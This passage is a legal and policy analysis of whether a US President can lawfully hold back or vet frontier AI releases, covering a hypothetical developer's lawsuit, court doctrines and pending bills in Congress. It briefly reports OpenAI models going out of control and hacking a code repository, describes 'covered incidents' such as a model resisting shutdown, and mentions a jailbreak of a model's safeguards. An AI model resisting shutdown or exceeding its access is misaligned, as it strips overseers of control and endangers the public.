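That test would be very hard for Larkfield to meet, because Congress never specifically prohibited the government from holding back chatbots, though it never gave the government that power either. Larkfield could argue that the test protects statutes that set out how to challenge an agency, and that no such statute covers the President. In *Reich*, the D.C. Circuit reviewed President Clinton's order on striker replacements outside the APA. But *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought *NRC v. Texas* might also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

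The third claim is that the President violated the Constitution by making law himself, as Truman did. The obstacle is *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had not followed the base-closing statute. The Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds the authority a statute gives him does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished the steel case because Truman's lawyers had admitted that no statute authorized the seizure.

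So citing the DPA may help the government even if the act does not support the order. Its lawyers can then describe the dispute as one about the statute's scope, which under *Dalton* is not a constitutional question. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes three D.C. Circuit panels that, within two months, used *Dalton* to reject separation-of-powers claims wherever the plaintiffs could have alleged a violation of a statute. In one, *Global Health Council v. Trump*, foreign aid recipients could not use the Constitution to challenge Trump's refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated. The journal argues that the panels misread both *Dalton* and Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case. That criticism seems right for an order like Larkfield's. If a President could avoid *Youngstown* by citing any statute at all, the decision would constrain only Presidents who cited none. Still, Lin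 also relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim.

The order's second legal basis, the Constitution, weakens the government's *Dalton* argument. Where the President relies on his own constitutional powers instead of the DPA, the judge has to decide whether he has them, and the steel case mostly favors Larkfield on that question.

### Deference and secret evidence

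The government would ask the judge to defer to its view that untested models endanger the country. How much the judge should defer depends on the kind of action the government is taking. Just Security proposes that courts first ask whether the action is an operational judgment, such as which software to put on a military system, or a legal sanction. Courts would defer substantially to operational judgments under this proposal. They would also ask whether the security reason fits the consequence the government has imposed.

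A ban on selling a chatbot to the public is not an operational judgment about the military's own equipment. The order also fits its purpose imperfectly, because the computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how well it can hack. The order would delay a large model that hacks badly and miss a smaller one that hacks well. The government could reasonably answer that it needs a threshold it can check before testing a model.

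Larkfield would also ask for the documents that Commerce had when it acted. In Anthropic's case, the government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government's account of the danger also changed during the lawsuit. Lin treated both facts as signs that the stated reason was not the real one. Commerce would be in a much better position if it had tested several models and written up the results before sending its letter.

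Some of the evidence would be classified. Judges can read it privately, and the government can sometimes keep it out of a case altogether by claiming that disclosure would reveal state secrets. But a company is usually entitled to see the unclassified evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, under a part of the DPA that bars courts from reviewing such decisions. The D.C. Circuit still held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

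Secrecy matters less to Larkfield's main claim, because a judge does not need to know how well the chatbot can hack in order to decide whether the DPA lets the government delay the chatbot's release.

### A race against 30 days

Final judgment would come much too late for this chatbot, so Larkfield would ask for emergency relief. Anthropic's two 2026 cases over its exclusion from Pentagon contracts give a rough idea of the timing:

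| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sued | March 9 | March 9 |
| The court ruled on emergency relief | March 26 (granted) | April 8 (denied) |
| The court decided the case | August 27 | September 25 |

The emergency rulings took 17 and 30 days, and the entire testing period in the invented order is 30 days. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, but it lasts only about two weeks unless the judge extends it.

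Judges weigh whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, how relief would affect the other side, and the public interest. The last two merge when the government is the defendant. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the D.C. Circuit's April order. The court accepted that Anthropic's losses were irreparable because the company could not recover the money later. It still refused relief, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against a court telling the military whose AI to use during a war.

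Larkfield's loss would be smaller than Anthropic's, since it would last a month and the order would delay its largest competitors too. But a ruling for Larkfield would intrude less on military decisions, because Larkfield is not asking the Army to use anything. The judge would probably consider the consequences of a wrong ruling. If Larkfield runs the chatbot on its own servers, it can switch the model off again, so she could allow the release while the NSA tests it. If Larkfield wants to post the weights for download, nobody could undo the release, so she would have good reason to leave the ban in place until she had studied the case.

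The losing side would appeal at once. In the steel case, a trial judge ruled against Truman at the end of April 1952, and the next day an appeals court let him keep the mills while the case continued. The Supreme Court ruled about a month later. Courts can move fast when the stakes are high enough, but even a case that quick would use up Larkfield's 30 days.

### Whom would a win protect?

If the judge blocked the order, Larkfield's competitors might still have to obey it. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. Such injunctions stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration*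 had counted 25 nationwide injunction cases in the first hundred days of Trump's second term. A judge may now block a policy only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

This limit matters less for frontier AI than for citizenship, because only a few companies would be subject to the order and each could bring its own case or join Larkfield's. It would matter more if a customer sued instead. A judge could bar Commerce from punishing Larkfield for serving that customer, but the customer would gain little if Larkfield did not want to launch a chatbot for a single firm.

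*CASA* also left other routes open. In *In CASA You Missed It*, Sohoni (2026) lists class actions, suits by associations and states, and remedies under the APA, and accuses the administration of reading the decision far too broadly. Judges have long used the APA to vacate, or set aside, unlawful agency rules for everyone. The Court said in a footnote, quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), that it was not deciding whether the APA allows this. Larkfield therefore has another reason to challenge an action by Commerce. The APA gives a judge no power to vacate the President's order itself, but if the department turned the order into a general rule, vacating that rule would free every developer from it.

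The government might ask the judge to send the rule back to Commerce for correction but leave it in force in the meantime. Judges sometimes agree when the mistake is procedural and removing the rule would be disruptive. Lin refused in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon's errors went beyond procedure, and because the government had shown no harm from the five months her earlier order had blocked its actions. If Commerce had no power to delay releases, it could not fix the rule by explaining it better. Lin also granted an injunction, because vacating the Pentagon's decisions would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out Trump's directive again.

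### Why the case may never reach judgment

Larkfield might decide not to sue. CAISI finished testing GPT-5.6 within weeks, and if the NSA offered to test Larkfield's chatbot in 13 days, the company would get to market sooner by cooperating than by suing. It would also need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. It would have little to fear from customers angry about the delay, because section 707 of the DPA protects companies from damages for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later holds the order invalid.

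If Larkfield does sue, the 30 days will run out before the court decides. A case becomes moot when the court has nothing left to remedy, but the end of the 30 days alone would not make this one moot. The order would still apply to Larkfield's next model, and courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon for a court to decide them and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff.

A challenge is harder to continue if the government withdraws the order. In principle, defendants who stop what they were doing still face a ruling unless they show that it could not reasonably be expected to happen again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the no-fly list and promised not to put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if he did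 the same things again. Lin applied the same rule to Anthropic's case, noting that the government still defended its actions and would not agree to a court order against them.

But a clear retreat by the government can end a case. In June 2026 another federal judge, Richard Leon, found a request to block Trump's proposed $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" moot after the Justice Department said it had abandoned the plan, according to NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to 'Anti-Weaponization Fund' Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* (2026). A President who formally revoked the vetting order and disclaimed any plan to replace it would have a fair chance of ending Larkfield's case. The President should not have that chance after lifting the ban only for Larkfield's chatbot and keeping the right to impose it again. Legion faced roughly that situation when it dropped its suit.

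These incentives favor the government when its legal argument is weak. It can impose a short delay, get most of what it wanted, and withdraw the order before a judge sets a precedent against it.

### If the order required only a report

Now suppose the order requires Larkfield to send Commerce the results of its hacking tests, but lets Larkfield release the chatbot whenever it likes. Larkfield could still sue, because it would have to do the work and hand over private information. Its customers would probably have no case, since they would get the chatbot on time.

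Larkfield's chance of winning would fall sharply. Section 705 of the DPA expressly covers reports, so the judge would mostly decide whether these results relate to national defense. Emergency relief would also be harder to get, because a few days of staff time is a small loss. The company's best argument for urgency would be that officials might leak its secrets, but a government promise to store the report securely might satisfy the judge.

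A partial win is more likely here. The judge could uphold the questions about attacks on power grids and strike one about political bias. Sending in the report would not necessarily end the case. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a dispute over tapes could continue after the tax authorities had received them, because a court could order the government to return or destroy its copies.

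### If the order covered only foreign access

Finally, if Commerce used export law to require a license before any foreign person uses Larkfield's chatbot, Larkfield would lose its best claim. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts functions under ECRA from most of the APA, including its rules on public comments and its whole chapter on judicial review. The two exceptions concern civil penalties. Larkfield therefore could not ask a judge to set the license requirement aside merely because Commerce had explained it badly or ignored evidence.

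Congress put the exemption in ECRA even though an appendix to a National Academies report had criticized a similar one in the previous export statute. The appendix argued that more judicial review would not harm national security if judges kept to legal questions and left foreign policy alone.

Larkfield could still bring constitutional claims, such as a free-speech challenge, because courts do not assume that Congress meant to bar them. It could also argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside ECRA, but it would have to meet the strict test for ultra vires review. A Chinese clothing company made this argument after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute.

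That test would change which of Larkfield's arguments was strongest. In an ordinary APA case, the company would stress that using a chatbot over the internet is not an export. Under ultra vires review, a judge might reject that argument simply because it rests on a debatable reading of the law. If Commerce relied on section 4817, the emerging-technology provision it cited against Anthropic, Larkfield would have a better argument that the section forbids controls on informational materials. This is the kind of specific prohibition needed to meet the test, though Larkfield would still have to persuade the judge that a chatbot's answers count as informational materials.

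The judge would probably also defer more to the government on the license requirement for foreigners, because deciding which foreigners may receive American technology is closer to foreign policy than deciding when Americans may use a chatbot. Larkfield would therefore have a much better chance of defeating the 30-day ban on all releases, even if both measures rested on a mistaken reading of the law.

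## What would an act of Congress add, and should it come first?

Whether Congress must act is a legal question, and the answer depends on what developers would be required to do. A President can probably use the DPA now to require them to report the results of hacking tests, but a general 30-day hold or an approval requirement needs a new statute, however urgent the danger. Whether the President should wait for Congress is a separate question of policy. It matters most where he has a real choice, because an existing law arguably gives him the power or because he could get the same result by pressuring companies.

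Whether the President can lawfully act without Congress is a separate question from whether he should, though people often confuse them. The slowness of Congress is a reason to want the President to have a power, but it isn't evidence that he has it. A reporting rule could also be lawful and still be a poor substitute for a statute.

### What Congress has in front of it

The Trump administration was asking for legislation before Mythos Preview alarmed Washington. It wanted one national framework to replace a patchwork of state rules, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, responded with a 291-page draft on March 18, 2026, according to Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026). The White House's own National Policy Framework for AI, also from March, included a national security recommendation, quoted by the Congressional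 Research Service, to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. With that wording, the White House did not ask Congress for mandatory testing, but it did not rule it out.

Members of Congress and one developer have since gone further. None of their proposals has become law.

| Proposal | Duties before release | Who could stop a model? | Court review | Last known step |
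|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Reports and access on request, including the weights. No fixed wait and no approval standard. | The Energy Department, if the developer does not cooperate | No special provision | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft | A public report of test results by release day. Access for private auditors. | A court, if the developer breaks the rules | The court decides whether to issue an injunction | Draft published June 2026 |
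| FRONTIER Act, taken from that draft | The same, with outside assessment for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal trial court in Washington, but only after a final order | Sent to House committees, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Introduced July 2026 |
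| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by outside evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court decides first, without deferring to the department | Leaked October 2026, under revision |

Only the first of these, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers submit to government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Until they complied, they could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

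The bill lists nationalization as one option for officials to study if AI far beyond human ability seems likely to arise. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, overstates this when it says the bill would make developers submit models "for potential nationalization" before getting permission to release them (Reason). The bill also sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible results. But it puts no time limit on the department's requests, and an official who wanted to hold up a release could keep asking for more data. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a foundation for governing advanced AI, but Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on it after the day the senators introduced it.

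The proposal with the most momentum is milder. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). On July 23, they introduced its frontier provisions as the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk no later than the day it released a new frontier model. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would get access to the company's systems and report to the department at least every six months.

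The leading bill in Congress relies on private evaluators and a power to stop a model in an emergency. It would not require anyone from the government to see a model before its release, so it would not create pre-deployment vetting in the usual sense. The bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with what happens after something goes wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major code repository, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut such models down. Under the bill, large AI companies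 would have to be able to switch their systems off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting a shutdown or killing at least 10 people through unintended conduct. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so if testers found that a new model could black out a city, the Secretary could not order a shutdown until the model did something similar outside testing.

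### The case for acting first

The Biden and Trump administrations both acted without waiting for Congress. Four arguments support them, though each has a reply.

#### AI is moving too fast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). If that is roughly right, a statute passed in 2028 could be too late for the models that matter most, whereas an executive order can take effect the day the President signs it.

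But a signed order still has to be put into effect. Biden's reporting rule was unfinished when he left office, more than a year after he signed his order. An order also saves little time if a court blocks it or CAISI has too few people to carry it out. The argument that an order is faster than an act of Congress is strongest for a report on one dangerous model, which a company could send in within days.

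#### Congress is too slow

Trahan has said that "Congress is struggling to keep up" with the frontier laboratories (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). She meant it as a reason to pass her bill, but a President could use the same words to justify going around Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

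*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out in reply that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. The history of the draft is more encouraging. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the news of Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to join him. A visible danger can evidently change the politics, as the Korean War did before Congress passed the DPA.

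Even so, the argument that Congress is slow is mostly accurate, and a President who waits for it to act should expect to wait for some time. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft was the best chance yet for major federal action, but industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it.

#### The executive branch has the secrets and the experts

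The NSA knows which hacking techniques foreign governments use and which American systems are exposed to them. Members of Congress mostly don't, and they could not debate a classified benchmark in public.

This is a good argument for letting the NSA write the tests, but it doesn't show that the President should decide alone whether testing is compulsory. Congress can leave technical questions to experts and still settle who must take part, how long a review may last and what happens afterward. For instance, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary explain an emergency order to congressional committees in a classified annex.

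#### An order is easier to revise

A computing threshold that makes sense this year may be useless in two years, once developers have learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. The President can change a threshold set by executive order overnight, whereas Congress might leave an outdated one in force for a decade.

How much this matters depends on how Congress writes the law. The Kill Switch Act would have officials update its main definitions every year by regulation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution of Congress before a new definition of a covered system could take effect. The FRONTIER Act is somewhere between the two. Under it, the Commerce Department would review its requirements for developers' safety plans at least once a year, but it could not lower the computing threshold, only raise it, so a smaller model that proved very good at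 hacking would stay outside the law until Congress acted again.

Ease of revision is also a risk, because a President who can rewrite a rule overnight can do so to help a company he likes.

### The case for a statute first

Those who want Congress to act first include law professors, right-leaning think tanks and some AI developers. Not all of them want strict rules, but they all dislike a system in which officials decide case by case without having to publish their reasons.

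#### Standards that a company can read

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". He was writing three days after the government's order against Fable 5, and he called that order standardless. The government had not made the order's legal basis public, and the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw in the model's safeguards was.

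The White House doesn't need a statute to publish a standard. It could have posted its framework for voluntary reviews in August but chose not to, whereas a statute would make publication mandatory.

A statute doesn't guarantee a clear standard either. The FRONTIER Act precisely defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It is much vaguer about how safe a model has to be. Evaluators would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite answers about the same model if one was thinking of new medicines and the other of new pathogens.

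#### Money for testers

Only Congress can give CAISI a bigger budget. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that he agreed CAISI's budget should rise from $20 million to $100 million a year, according to Steidler's *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*.

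Money is the weakest reason to hold off on an order, though, because Congress could fund CAISI in an ordinary spending bill without making testing mandatory. A testing law also might not provide money. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program but authorizes no funds for it. The FRONTIER Act omits the $100 million that was in the June draft and provides only for fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

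#### Penalties and a way to appeal

A statute can add penalties and a right of appeal, which the voluntary reviews lack. A developer that defied an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and an executive who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

In return, the company would get much more procedural protection than Anthropic got in June. The order would have to describe the risk, the conditions for lifting the order and, if the problem could be fixed, how to fix it. Officials would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem before issuing the order, unless the danger was too immediate. The Commerce Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy within three days.

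The bill would delay most court review. A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, and during that time the developer could get a hearing inside the Commerce Department but not a judge's ruling on whether the danger was real. The developer could go to court immediately only to argue that the power to issue such orders was unconstitutional. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 18 days, and under this bill another outage of that length could begin and end before any judge had authority to look at the evidence.

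If a court treated releasing a model as speech, that gap might not satisfy *Freedman*, which requires a judge to rule promptly. Congress could avoid this by letting a provisional order take effect at once but requiring the department to defend it in court within, say, two weeks.

#### Protection from favoritism

In an essay published days before the June 12 letter, Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Amodei, whose company the Pentagon had already blacklisted, also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein).

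The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. If the bill became law, a President who ignored the procedure would be in Jackson's third category, the one in which Truman lost the steel seizure case.

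The phrase about the ground for an order could let officials avoid the bill. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one about Fable 5, citing a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, the bill would probably apply. But if the letter cited foreign spies and didn't mention catastrophe, the department could argue that its export powers were untouched. The developer would then have to prove the officials' real reason, the same difficulty Anthropic faced in its case against the Pentagon.

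Even under the procedure, a Secretary whom the President can fire would make the decision. Congress might once have given the job to an independent commission, but after *Slaughter* the President could probably fire the commissioners too. So a statute can't prevent favoritism, but it can make favoritism easier to detect and challenge, mainly by requiring written reasons and reports to Congress.

#### Surviving the next election

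Steidler, who writes for the Lexington Institute think tank, supports the voluntary reviews but fears they won't last. The next President could revoke the order or replace it with harsher restrictions, and some developers will find ways around it in the meantime. He also argues that the public will blame the administration for any disaster whether or not it has asked Congress for a law.

A statute's durability would preserve bad rules as well as good ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. If Congress follows the same pattern, it may pass only a weak statute. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier safety, so a weak federal law might replace stronger state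 laws.

A time limit would reduce that risk. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its override.

### Who should be able to block a release?

The sharpest disagreement is over how the government could block a dangerous model. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Those thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim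 reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and he expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

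After the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export order, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. But in June its chief executive, Amodei, had asked for a government able to act on an outside assessment, and under the draft a judge would owe that assessment no deference. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company had come to fear enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on anyone.

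After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite its language on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The main difference between the two bills is who bears the risk of delay. If a court must rule first, the public could go on using a dangerous model during the litigation. If the Secretary can act first, the developer and its customers may lose a harmless product for weeks. For a hosted model with a disputed flaw, the developer's loss is limited, and the company can switch the model back on. Once a developer has posted weights online, however, a ruling would be worthless. This suggests a rule that neither bill contains, under which the government could act first but would have to justify itself to a judge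 quickly, and the initial hold would be longer for open weights than for a hosted chatbot.

### What a President could do in the meantime

Waiting for Congress carries risks that anyone arguing for a statute first should acknowledge. Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a President who learns of a dangerous model can only send an export letter of doubtful legality, make an untested claim of emergency power, or call the company.

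Acting before Congress also has drawbacks, which depend on what the President does. A rule requiring developers to report hacking tests before release would rest on existing statutory text and leave the release decision with the company. It would also give Congress evidence it now lacks, such as how often new models cross a dangerous threshold and how long a proper test takes. The main worry is that a stopgap would reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. Having the rule expire after two years would help, as would sending Congress a request for legislation the day the rule is issued.

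The case for the President acting before Congress is much weaker for waiting periods and approvals. To impose them, he would have to stretch a statute or rely on companies' fear of him, and each success would give the White House less reason to ask Congress for a power with limits. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticized Executive Order 14409 for setting up the framework of a regulatory system without making it mandatory. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but only Congress can make waiting periods and approvals mandatory.
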